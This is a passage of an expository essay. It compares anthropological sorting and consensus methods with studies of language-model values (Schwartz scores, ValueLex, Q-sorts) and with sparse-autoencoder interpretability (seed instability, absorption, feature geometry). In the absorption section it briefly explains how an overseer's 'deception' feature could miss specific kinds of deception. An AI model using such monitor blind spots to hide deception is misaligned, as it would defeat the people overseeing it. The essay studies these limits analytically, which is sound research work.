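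The Menominee experts may have sorted the fish differently because they knew more about where fish live. To test this, the researchers asked 14 experts from each group to sort 40 fish by shared habitat. If a fish lived in several habitats, the researchers made extra copies of its card so that it could go in more than one pile, which an ordinary pile sort does not allow. This time the groups' sorts did not differ reliably.

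The speed of questioning also affected the experts' answers. In another task, they had about six to ten seconds per question to say how each of 21 fish affected each of the others. Menominee experts reported relations in 62 per cent of cases and majority-culture experts in 46 per cent. The majority-culture experts thought mainly of adult fish, so they would say, for example, that northern pike eat walleye but not that a large walleye may eat a small pike.

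About a year later, the researchers repeated 34 of the pairs at a slower pace, with about 30 seconds for each. For these pairs, majority-culture experts reported an average of 29.3 relations, up from 17.3, and Menominee experts reported 32.6, up from 28.3. The difference between the groups was no longer reliable. Medin and colleagues conclude that the experts had similar knowledge but that different parts of it came to mind first. Ross and Medin call such tendencies "habits of the mind".

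These groups were small, and failing to find a difference does not prove that their knowledge was identical. The slower task also began as a filler in another interview and included only some of the same participants. But the extra time mainly helped the group that had reported fewer relations, and most of what they added concerned eggs, young fish and mutual effects, as one would expect if they already knew these things but had not thought of them quickly. The free sort had revealed a real difference in how the experts organised their knowledge, and the changed instructions and slower pace showed that this was not a difference in what they knew.

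## The values of language models: word lists and sorts

The fish experts in Wisconsin grouped fish differently when the instructions changed, but the researchers could give them all a list of the same fish names. Nobody has a comparable list of values. Most researchers who study the values of language models use a list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognise ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranged them in a circle, where neighbours such as achievement and power tend to go together and opposites such as power and universalism tend to conflict.

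### Ten scores for any respondent

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, scored 106 language models on Schwartz's values. They took 242 questions about religion, politics, economics and society from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They placed each question in 625 imagined situations, so each model answered about 150,000 prompts. They also marked every question +1, −1 or 0 for each value, depending on whether it counted towards the value, counted against it or had no bearing on it. A model's score on value *k* is

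vₖ = Σ_q w(q, k) · Σ_a P(a | q) · φₖ(a)

where w(q, k) is the mark for question *q*, P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer *a*, and φₖ turns the answer into a number.

This formula gives ten scores to anything that answers the questions, including a program that picks answers at random. If a model answered based only on the strength of the evidence for each claim, its answers would still raise some scores and lower others, depending on how the researchers had marked the questions, but the result would not mention evidence. The method therefore always produces a result in Schwartz's terms, and researchers can learn only the sizes of the scores from it.

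Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries in the survey were from each other, so the models' answers were unusual by human standards. But the scores can describe this difference only along ten dimensions chosen for people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for "LLM-native" methods.

Studies that use the same ten value names also disagree. Stimulation ranked first for nine of the twelve models that Zhang and colleagues list as closed-source, and security was not among the top three for any model in their main table. *Value Portrait* tested 44 models and found that they favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. The stimulation score may also be based on very few of the 242 survey questions, since it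 moved only in steps of one eighth in Zhang and colleagues' steering experiments.

### Lists in the model's own words

Before a pile sort, anthropologists often ask respondents for an open-ended list of items, called a free list. Psychologists have a similar tradition based on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the differences people care about most eventually get their own words. They used it to derive the main dimensions of personality from dictionary adjectives.

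Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) applied both ideas to language models in *Beyond Human Norms*, using a method called ValueLex. They gave more than 30 models 15 prompts, such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system." They created 525 "respondents" by varying settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. The respondents produced 43,884 words, which the researchers reduced to 197 value terms.

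Biedma and colleagues grouped the terms by which ones appeared together and which had similar meanings, then had GPT-4 name the groups. The three resulting dimensions were competence ("accuracy", "helpful"), character ("empathy", "altruism") and integrity ("fairness", "transparency"). They conclude that language models have a structured value system that differs from the human one.

The lists may instead show how developers train assistants to describe themselves. Models that had learned only to predict text gave a more varied set of 564 terms, including "religion", "family", "money" and "marriage", and those terms formed groups that resembled Schwartz's. The prompts may also have affected the lists, since eight of the 15 stated that the model was a language model, which would favour words like "accuracy" over words like "marriage". The grouping by meaning relied on how similarly words are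 used in ordinary text, so it would put "kindness" near "empathy" whether or not the models connected them.

Biedma and colleagues also report that the three dimensions do not conflict in the way Schwartz's values do. A free list is a poor test of conflict, because a respondent who leaves out a word may reject the value or may not have thought of it.

### From free text to five factors

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid relying on self-description. Their method has five steps:

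1. Collect text that language models have written, and have a model pick out short statements that express values.
2. Have another model, Kaleido, name the values behind each statement.
3. Merge names that mean nearly the same thing, keeping the more frequent one. This reduced 1,183 names to 123.
4. Ask many models for advice, using one question written for each of the 123 values, and have a scoring model rate how far the answers support each value. A typical question asks whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well.
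5. Find which values rise and fall together across the models.

The last step is a kind of factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many measured ones. If models that score high on equity also score high on empathy and teamwork, a single factor may account for all three. In symbols,

X = FΛᵀ + ε

where X holds the measured scores, F holds each respondent's scores on the factors, and ε is whatever the factors leave unexplained. Λ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each value is tied to each factor. Equity and empathy had loadings of 0.890 and 0.885 on the same factor. If they shared nothing else, the correlation between them would be the product of the two, about 0.79.

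Ye and colleagues used principal components analysis, a close relative of this method. The researcher still has to choose how many factors to keep. Their plot suggested five or six, and they kept five because the scores within each were consistent. They also removed some values to make the pattern clearer. For each factor, the table shows the values with the largest loadings and the most strongly correlated Schwartz value.

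| Factor | Values with the largest loadings | Strongest correlation with a Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | benevolence, 0.645 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | security, −0.779 |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | security, 0.624 |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | achievement, 0.655 |
| Rationality | objectivity, evidence-based, logic | universalism, 0.465 |

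Rationality correlated below 0.5 with each of Schwartz's ten values, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that models' values diverge from people's. It is the best candidate here for a category that the human theory lacks, but several human values could still predict it together. If the ten values were independent, they would together account for about 42 per cent of the variation in rationality. They are not independent, so the real figure could be higher or lower. People also value logic and evidence, though Schwartz gave them no category of their own.

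"Unbiased" belonged to social responsibility, with a loading of 0.777, while "objectivity" and "neutrality" belonged to rationality. This smaller result is harder to explain as a copy of a human list, because many English speakers would have put "unbiased" with "neutrality". The models may separate fairness between people from detachment about facts, or the scoring model may treat "unbiased" as meaning "fair".

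### How human categories return

Human categories entered the five-factor study at almost every step. One of the four text collections came from *ValueBench* (2024), which draws its 453 values from 44 psychological questionnaires written for people. Another came from research on AI safety, so it probably contained many questions about harm and rule-breaking. Kaleido's developers trained it to recognise human values, rights and duties. The main evidence for the scoring model is that it matches psychologists' judgements about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also named the factors themselves, and they called one "self-competence" although it includes "recognition" and "impact", which fit that name only loosely.

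The instructions given to the models may have had the largest effect. Ye and colleagues tested 33 models under 21 instructions each and counted the 693 combinations as separate subjects. One instruction was the usual request to be a helpful assistant, and one concerned animal welfare. Each of the other 19 told the model to hold a value from a later, more detailed version of Schwartz's theory, such as wanting an exciting life or obeying all rules. Factor analysis describes whatever varies among respondents, and much of the variation here came from those instructions, so a risk-taking factor that ran opposite to security is unsurprising. Rationality's weak link to Schwartz's values is more interesting because none of the instructions called for it.

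Ye and colleagues used these instructions because changing the temperature, as Biedma and colleagues did in ValueLex, hardly changes a model's values. This is a fair criticism. Ye and colleagues also object that the ValueLex lists contain nothing close to Schwartz's achievement, self-direction or hedonism, but this treats a human theory as the standard for a method meant to discover whether models depart from it. Their own evidence of hedonism includes the belief that art should bring joy instead of financial stress. This was advice to a user, and a model can recommend joy to people without having hedonism among its own values.

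They also tested whether their system was more useful than Schwartz's. It correctly predicted which of two models was safer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Schwartz's four broad groups and 74 per cent for his ten values. The results varied so much between trials that the lead over the four groups may be due to chance. The five factors also fitted new data better by most measures, but still poorly. They scored 0.68 on one standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9.

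Value words can also come from real conversations. Huang (2025) used a language model to extract 3,307 different AI values from them. Such a list depends less on questionnaires because users chose the topics, but the names of the values still came from a model trained on human text.

### A forced ranking of 140 statements

In a Q-sort, respondents rank statements by placing them in columns that each hold a fixed number. Unlike a pile sort, a Q-sort requires trade-offs, because a respondent who values everything must still rank something last. The psychologist William Stephenson developed the technique in the mid-twentieth century. Researchers usually correlate respondents rather than statements, so each factor represents a viewpoint that several people share.

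In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave the same Q-sort to 35 people and 12 language models. The Q-sort arranged 140 moral statements, such as that rules should apply equally to everyone, in nine columns from lowest to highest priority. The columns held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements. The people filled the columns directly, while the models ranked all 140 statements and a program divided each ranking into columns of those sizes. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 sorts in total.

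The people's sorts produced three viewpoints, which the researchers called empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5). The models' rankings had little in common with any of these viewpoints. For each model at each temperature, Zheng and colleagues correlated the average ranking with the closest human viewpoint. The median correlation was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332.

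Some models also sorted inconsistently. GPT-5.1's repeated sorts had an average correlation of 0.473 at the lower temperature. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.099 at that temperature and 0.302 at the higher one. This check used only three runs per wording, but such low correlations make it doubtful that the sort measured a stable order of priorities.

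Two Qwen3 models, by contrast, gave the same ranking every time. This could mean that they had fixed priorities, but a model that returned the statements in the order it received them would be just as consistent. Zheng and colleagues checked that each ranking included every statement once and that the models explained their extreme choices, but a copied list could pass both checks. Shuffling the statements between runs would help distinguish these possibilities.

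Their main measure of alignment, which compares each model's map of the statements with the human map, has a further problem. Both maps were built from the sorts, but the human map came from differences between viewpoints, while a model's map depended largely on differences between its own repeated runs. Qwen3's runs gave identical rankings, so they produced no usable map. GPT-5.1 had the highest score on one of the two measures, 0.372, and was among the least consistent models. The average rankings are easier to interpret.

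In the Q-sort, the respondents did the ranking, but the statements they ranked came from human theories of morality. The researchers built the set around Schwartz's 19 refined values and covered them unevenly. Forty-two statements concerned justice and the welfare of all people, and one concerned pleasure. None concerned stimulation, the value that came first for many models in Zhang and colleagues' study, so a model that prized novelty above everything could not have shown it.

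### Cultural consensus analysis

Anthropologists who ask many people about illness or plants may not know the right answers themselves. In 1986, A. Kimball Romney, who had run the kinship triads with D'Andrade, and two colleagues published a solution called cultural consensus analysis. It tests whether the answers fit a single shared answer key, then estimates both the key and how well each respondent knows it.

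The method relies on people who know the same key agreeing with one another, so it can score them without looking up the correct answers. If respondent *i*'s answers correlate with the key at cᵢ, and respondents have nothing in common except the key, the agreement between *i* and *j* should be cᵢcⱼ. Suppose Ana and Ben agree at 0.72, Ana and Cal at 0.45, and Ben and Cal at 0.40. Then Ana's score squared is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so her score is 0.9. The same calculation gives Ben 0.8 and Cal 0.5.

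With more respondents, the researcher runs a factor analysis on a table of all the agreements. If the first factor is much larger than the second, a single key is plausible. Each person's loading on the first factor is their "competence", and the key is an average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence. Competence means only agreement with the group, so someone who knows better than everyone else will score badly.

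Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used this method to compare ten language models with people in ten countries on 12 topics from the World Values Survey. They used six prompts to ask each model to answer as people from each country would, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They estimated separate keys for people and models. The table gives the averages on four topics for Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, which they chose for their low ethnic diversity.

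| Topic | Questions on which the two keys matched (per cent) | Variation explained by the first factor, models minus people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88 | +12 |
| Religious values | 80 | +18 |
| Science and technology | 48 | +15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36 | −31 |

On corruption and religion, the models' answers mostly matched the human consensus but were more alike than people's answers. On science and technology, the models' answers were also more alike than people's, but they usually differed from the human consensus. On happiness, the models' answers were much less alike than people's.

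Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found a similar loss of variety with open answers. They collected 588 morals that people in 14 language communities drew from summaries of novels, then had models answer as native speakers from the same places. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that resembled the human ones and were preferred by human judges, but the models' morals varied less between languages and drew on fewer values. Wu and Piper sorted the morals into Schwartz's ten categories, though some fit awkwardly. For example, one person's moral for a Korean story, "Fate always finds you," doesn't clearly belong in any of them.

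Both studies prompted models to speak for a country or community, so the results show how the models represent other people's views. A test of the models' own values would leave that instruction out.

### Prompts, runs and models as respondents

Consensus analysis assumes that respondents answer independently except for what they share through the answer key. Villagers who discussed the questions beforehand violate this assumption somewhat, and copies of one model violate it much more. The studies in this section all used a small number of models to produce a larger number of cases.

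| Study | Cases | Models | How one model became several cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biedma and colleagues | 525 | more than 30 | settings such as temperature |
| Ye and colleagues | 693 | 33 | 21 instructions |
| Zheng and colleagues | 240 | 12 | ten runs at each of two temperatures |
| Pothugunta and Lalor | 60 | 10 | six prompts |

Repeated answers can look like consensus. Suppose Pothugunta and Lalor's ten models had nothing in common, but each gave the same answers to all six prompts. The first factor would explain 10 per cent of the variation, compared with less than 2 per cent for 60 unrelated respondents. Five of the ten models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and if those five always gave the same answers as each other while the other models remained unrelated, the first factor would explain 50 per cent. A researcher might then mistake the effect of Alibaba's training for a consensus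 among language models.

What should count as a respondent depends on the question. For a claim about language models in general, each model is at most one respondent, however many times it is interviewed, and closely related models may each need to count as less than one. For a claim about a single model, its runs and prompts are the right cases, and consensus analysis can test whether they share one answer key. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat each model's answers as a distribution instead of a single point. Each of the 21 instructions in Ye and colleagues' study asks the model to play a character. Factors found that way may describe differences among a model's characters, which are reasonable to study but are not the same as differences among models.

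### Profiles that change with the setting

Psychologists usually expect a person's values to stay fairly stable across situations. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, warn that this assumption is harder to make for models because they are sensitive to prompts, and that a value may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

Zhang and colleagues used situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Situations involving social norms significantly changed eight of the ten scores, and those involving hierarchy changed six. Asking models to reason before answering raised hedonism and achievement slightly and lowered power. Power, stimulation and hedonism were the easiest to shift, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. The profiles therefore reflected more than noise, but a single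 set of ten scores would not show which values depended on the situation.

The five-factor study found more stability. Ye and colleagues compared two profiles for each of 17 models under the ordinary assistant instruction, one from their value questions and one from prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The two correlated at 0.87 on average, but at only 0.19 for an early Mistral model. The average is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because each profile has only five scores. If nearly all assistants score high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking, one model's profile will also correlate well with another model's. A better test would check whether each model's second profile resembles its own first profile more than the first profiles of the other 16.

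## Features in language models: sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need the questions, instructions or scoring models that introduced human categories into the five-factor study of values. A researcher runs ordinary text through a language model, saves the activations, and trains a second network to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list. These entries are called features, and nobody specifies what they should stand for.

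Still, many features look like concepts. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) mentions early features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers, and a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic used to make a chatbot bring up the bridge in its answers. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would list every concept a model uses. Such a list would be an emic description of the model.

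### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *z*, which holds one strength for each feature, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the numbers in the matrices W and the offsets b. Each feature has a fixed direction in the decoder, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the offset. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mostly used SAEs with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They trained these SAEs on GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model whose activations have 768 numbers.

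The sparsity rule, σ, sets most of the strengths to zero. The TopK rule keeps the *k* largest and discards the rest. The older ReLU rule removes only negative values, so it needs a penalty in the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation, the second is the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between them. Another rule, JumpReLU, sets a feature's strength to zero if it is below a threshold that the SAE learns for that feature.

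Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a TopK SAE has three features and keeps one. To keep the arithmetic simple, there are no offsets, and the encoder scores each feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the results.

| Feature | Direction | Score for activation (3, 4) | Score for activation (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
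| B | (0, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 2.6 |

For (3, 4), the SAE keeps C and rebuilds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with no error. For (3, 1), it keeps A and rebuilds (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. Training repeats this for hundreds of millions of activations and adjusts the encoder and decoder slightly each time to reduce the error.

Features A and B could also rebuild (3, 4) together, with strengths of 3 and 4. The penalty would then be 7λ, compared with 5λ for C alone. If A stood for "blue" and B for "square", the loss would be lower with a separate feature for "blue square". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the example to three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every object, but each object needs two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, each object needs only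 one. A larger SAE may therefore learn the nine combinations even if the language model represents colour and shape separately.

### Labels from a second model

A trained SAE is a list of numbered directions, too long for anyone to study by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They show it texts in which a feature is strongly active and texts in which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the label, they give a model the label and a mixture of texts and ask which texts should activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 active and 100 inactive texts for each feature. The labels scored 0.72 out of 1 on average, and a quarter scored below 0.62.

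The labelling step reintroduces human vocabulary, because the labelling model learned its words from people. It will also produce a phrase for almost any set of texts. Peng and colleagues treat a concept as something that ordinary language can describe. By that standard, a feature that fits no description is uninterpretable, even if it matches a category that the language model uses all the time.

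The usual check is also lenient, because it draws inactive texts at random and most of them are unlike the texts that activate the feature. Frake pointed out that a rule for identifying hamburgers must exclude similar things, such as hot dogs, but can ignore rainbows. The label "legal citations" would do well against random texts even if the feature responded only to the names of countries in citations from one court.

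Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and found that feature labels could score highly even though the model had learned nothing from text. An untrained network still gives different tokens different activations, so a feature can respond reliably to one word, and a label that names the word will be accurate.

### Different seeds, different features

SAE training begins from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If features were the language model's own categories, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with different seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open research model, using the same text in the same order. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. An algorithm paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction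 and once by decoder direction. The researchers counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Unshared features tended to have worse labels, but some were easy to interpret. One seed produced a feature for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, whose label scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE seemed to respond to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would not have known that the first feature was possible. Many different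 lists of features rebuild the activations about equally well, so Burling's objection to componential analysis applies here too.

Gerasimov and colleagues obtained more encouraging results with a smaller list and a test that compared only decoder directions. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared, on average, in about 75 per cent of the others. Roughly half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. With ten times as much training, about 8 per cent were still unstable.

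When the researchers removed some of the stable features from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2, the model's predictions became much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for how rarely they are active, did much less harm. The labels also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39 per cent of labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of labels for unstable features and 32 per cent of those for stable ones.

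Stability also distinguished the GPT-2 with random weights, since few of its features reappeared from run to run even though their labels were plausible. Reappearance is therefore better evidence than a plausible label that a feature reflects something the language model has learned. Similarly, a branch in a pile sort is more credible if the respondent makes it again on another day. But SAEs of the same design may share a bias whose effects would reappear in every run.

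In every run, the unstable features lay mostly in the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. However, their directions within that region differed between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 80 unrelated features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a region, the language model may have a stable structure that no single feature captures.

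### No natural size

The researcher also decides how many features an SAE has, and Leask and colleagues asked whether any number is the right one. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, then added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice.

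They found both kinds. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had no similar feature. In other cases, a broad feature splits into narrower ones as the number of features increases. Earlier researchers had found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE, including one for letters and one for digits.

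Larger SAEs added missing features and split broad ones, but some of their features were combinations, like "blue square". Even the largest SAE may therefore not come close to a complete list of basic categories. To separate these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 features. This second SAE represented each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

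When GPT-4o-mini saw only the labels of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. However, the simpler directions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original ones, so "Einstein" may include something that its parts leave out. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task. That is reasonable, but the number of categories then depends on the investigator, as it did when a change of unit turned three Tzeltal kinds of corn into one.

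### Absorption

When an SAE has both a general feature and a specific one, the general feature may stop activating on the cases the specific one covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that particular word was active instead.

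Switching off the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for S over other letters when it had to give the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues repeated the test after removing the part of the feature that lay along the "starts with S" direction. For this word, the "short" feature had taken over the role of the more general "starts with S" feature, which they call absorption.

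The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. Two features with strengths of 1 can reconstruct their sum, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing midway between them can do it with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. An SAE can reduce its penalty this way whenever the specific thing never occurs without the general one. In a test with four artificial features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE's feature for the general one stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

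An overseer who relied on a "deception" feature could therefore miss any kind of deception that had its own feature, and reading the texts that activate the general feature most would not reveal the gap. The gap would also be poor evidence about the model's categories. English speakers who call oaks trees but call a scrub oak a shrub really are making an exception. The exception for "short", however, exists only in the SAE, because Gemma can spell the word and an ordinary probe still detects the S.

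### The geometry built into each design

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design favours concepts with a certain geometry. The encoder determines the shape of the region in which a feature can be active, and a feature can isolate a concept only if the concept fits a region of that shape. The last row of the table describes SpaDE, their own design.

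| Design | Where a feature is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | within certain ranges of angle | concepts differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a learned point | concepts lie at a distance from one another |

A single flat boundary cannot always separate one concept from the others, even in one dimension. If three concepts lie along a line at positions 1, 2 and 3, a single cut can isolate the first or the last, but not the middle one.

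Hindupur and colleagues tested this with artificial clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU features matched one cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, because a straight line could separate it from the rest. Their scores never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK features did only moderately well on both.

TopK has a different weakness. It uses the same number of active features, *k*, for every activation, although some concepts vary in more dimensions than others. The researchers made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE could account for 80 per cent of the variation in a cluster only if *k* was larger than the number of dimensions in which the cluster varied. A TopK SAE with a *k* that suits simple concepts will therefore describe complex ones badly.

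SpaDE avoids both problems by storing a point wᵢ for each feature and computing

z = sparsemax(−β‖x − wᵢ‖²)

where sparsemax turns the scores into weights that add up to one and are zero for all but the nearest points, and β controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Features can be active in small regions, and the number of active features can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. On a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, it also learned features that matched the parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU features scored lower.

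The comparison favours SpaDE, since Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the two difficulties they tested. SpaDE can also be too specific, and it split one of the artificial clusters in two. They offer it as an example of fitting the design to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose. They make a convincing general point that a poorly suited SAE still produces a full list of features, with nothing in the list to show which concepts did not fit. Similarly, a successive pile sort produces a tree even for someone who does not think of fish as a hierarchy.

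### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts may not correspond to separate features in any autoencoder design. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, the temperature, the year or the colour. The days formed a ring, and the colours formed a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness. In each case, nearby points had similar meanings. Mathematicians call such smooth curves and surfaces manifolds.

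An SAE has only straight directions, but Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways it can represent a curve, which they call capture, shattering and dilution. In capture, a small, fixed group of features serves as coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, separate features each cover their own stretch. In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, and there are more of them than the curve requires. The researchers trained five SAE designs on Llama and mostly found dilution. On the curve for years, some features responded to the final digit, so they were active every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

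*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its study, uses temperature as an example. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one about extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but someone who found them in a list of thousands would conclude that Llama has two categories, when the activations form one continuous scale. Colour words also divide a continuous range, but speakers made those divisions, whereas the autoencoder made these. Curves may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because a curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways.

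To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues examined which features are active at the same time. They used an Ising model, a tool from physics, in which the probability of a pattern *s* of active and inactive features is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ reflects how often it is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to be active together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other features. A strong link of either sign counts as evidence that two features belong to the same group. Exclusion matters, as it did to Frake, because answers to the same question, such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday", rule each other out.

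The method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which arranged scientific passages by how uncertain or imprecise their measurements were. The researchers named this category, but no prompt or question had suggested it, so it is a good candidate for one of the model's own categories. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

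### Discovering concepts or building them in

Peng and colleagues argue that the most discouraging tests of SAEs used them for the wrong kind of task, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation cannot contain more information about that concept than the original activation. SAEs are more useful for open questions, such as which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline. In one of the discouraging tests, classifiers based on SAE features did no better than ordinary probes on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. In another, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAE features at making a model write about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

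This distinction explains the mixed record well, and the group of features for measurement uncertainty supports it. However, the "unknown" concepts that Peng and colleagues have in mind may be familiar ones. The concept of surprise, for example, counts as unknown if the researcher did not expect it to predict clicks. Finding a familiar concept in an unexpected place is easier than recognising a category that has no name. Gaps in the list also matter less for discovery than for monitoring, because a researcher who misses a hypothesis loses only an idea, while a monitor that misses a kind of deception has failed at its task.

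*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, argues that activations can be divided along infinitely many directions and that nothing marks one division as correct. The company therefore built concepts into its language model, Steerling-8B, during training instead of decomposing it afterward. The model represents text using about 33,000 concepts that it learned under supervision, about 100,000 that it discovered without supervision, and a remainder that covers everything else. The discovered concepts include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode (garbled characters).

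Guide Labs labels each discovered concept with the words it weights most heavily. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the supervised ones. Concepts that are part of a model's own computation are more plausibly its categories than features fitted afterwards. But people chose the supervised concepts, which probably affected what was left for the model to discover, and the remainder may contain categories that fit neither list. The method also can't be used to study models that developers have already trained in the usual way.

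### Back to neurons

Other researchers have returned to neurons, the units that the model already has. Each neuron in a layer computes a single number and adds a fixed direction to the activation in proportion to that number. Nobody has to train a second network to find neurons or decide how many there should be. Most researchers had given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

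Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Some apparent mixtures make sense as the result of gradual growth. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

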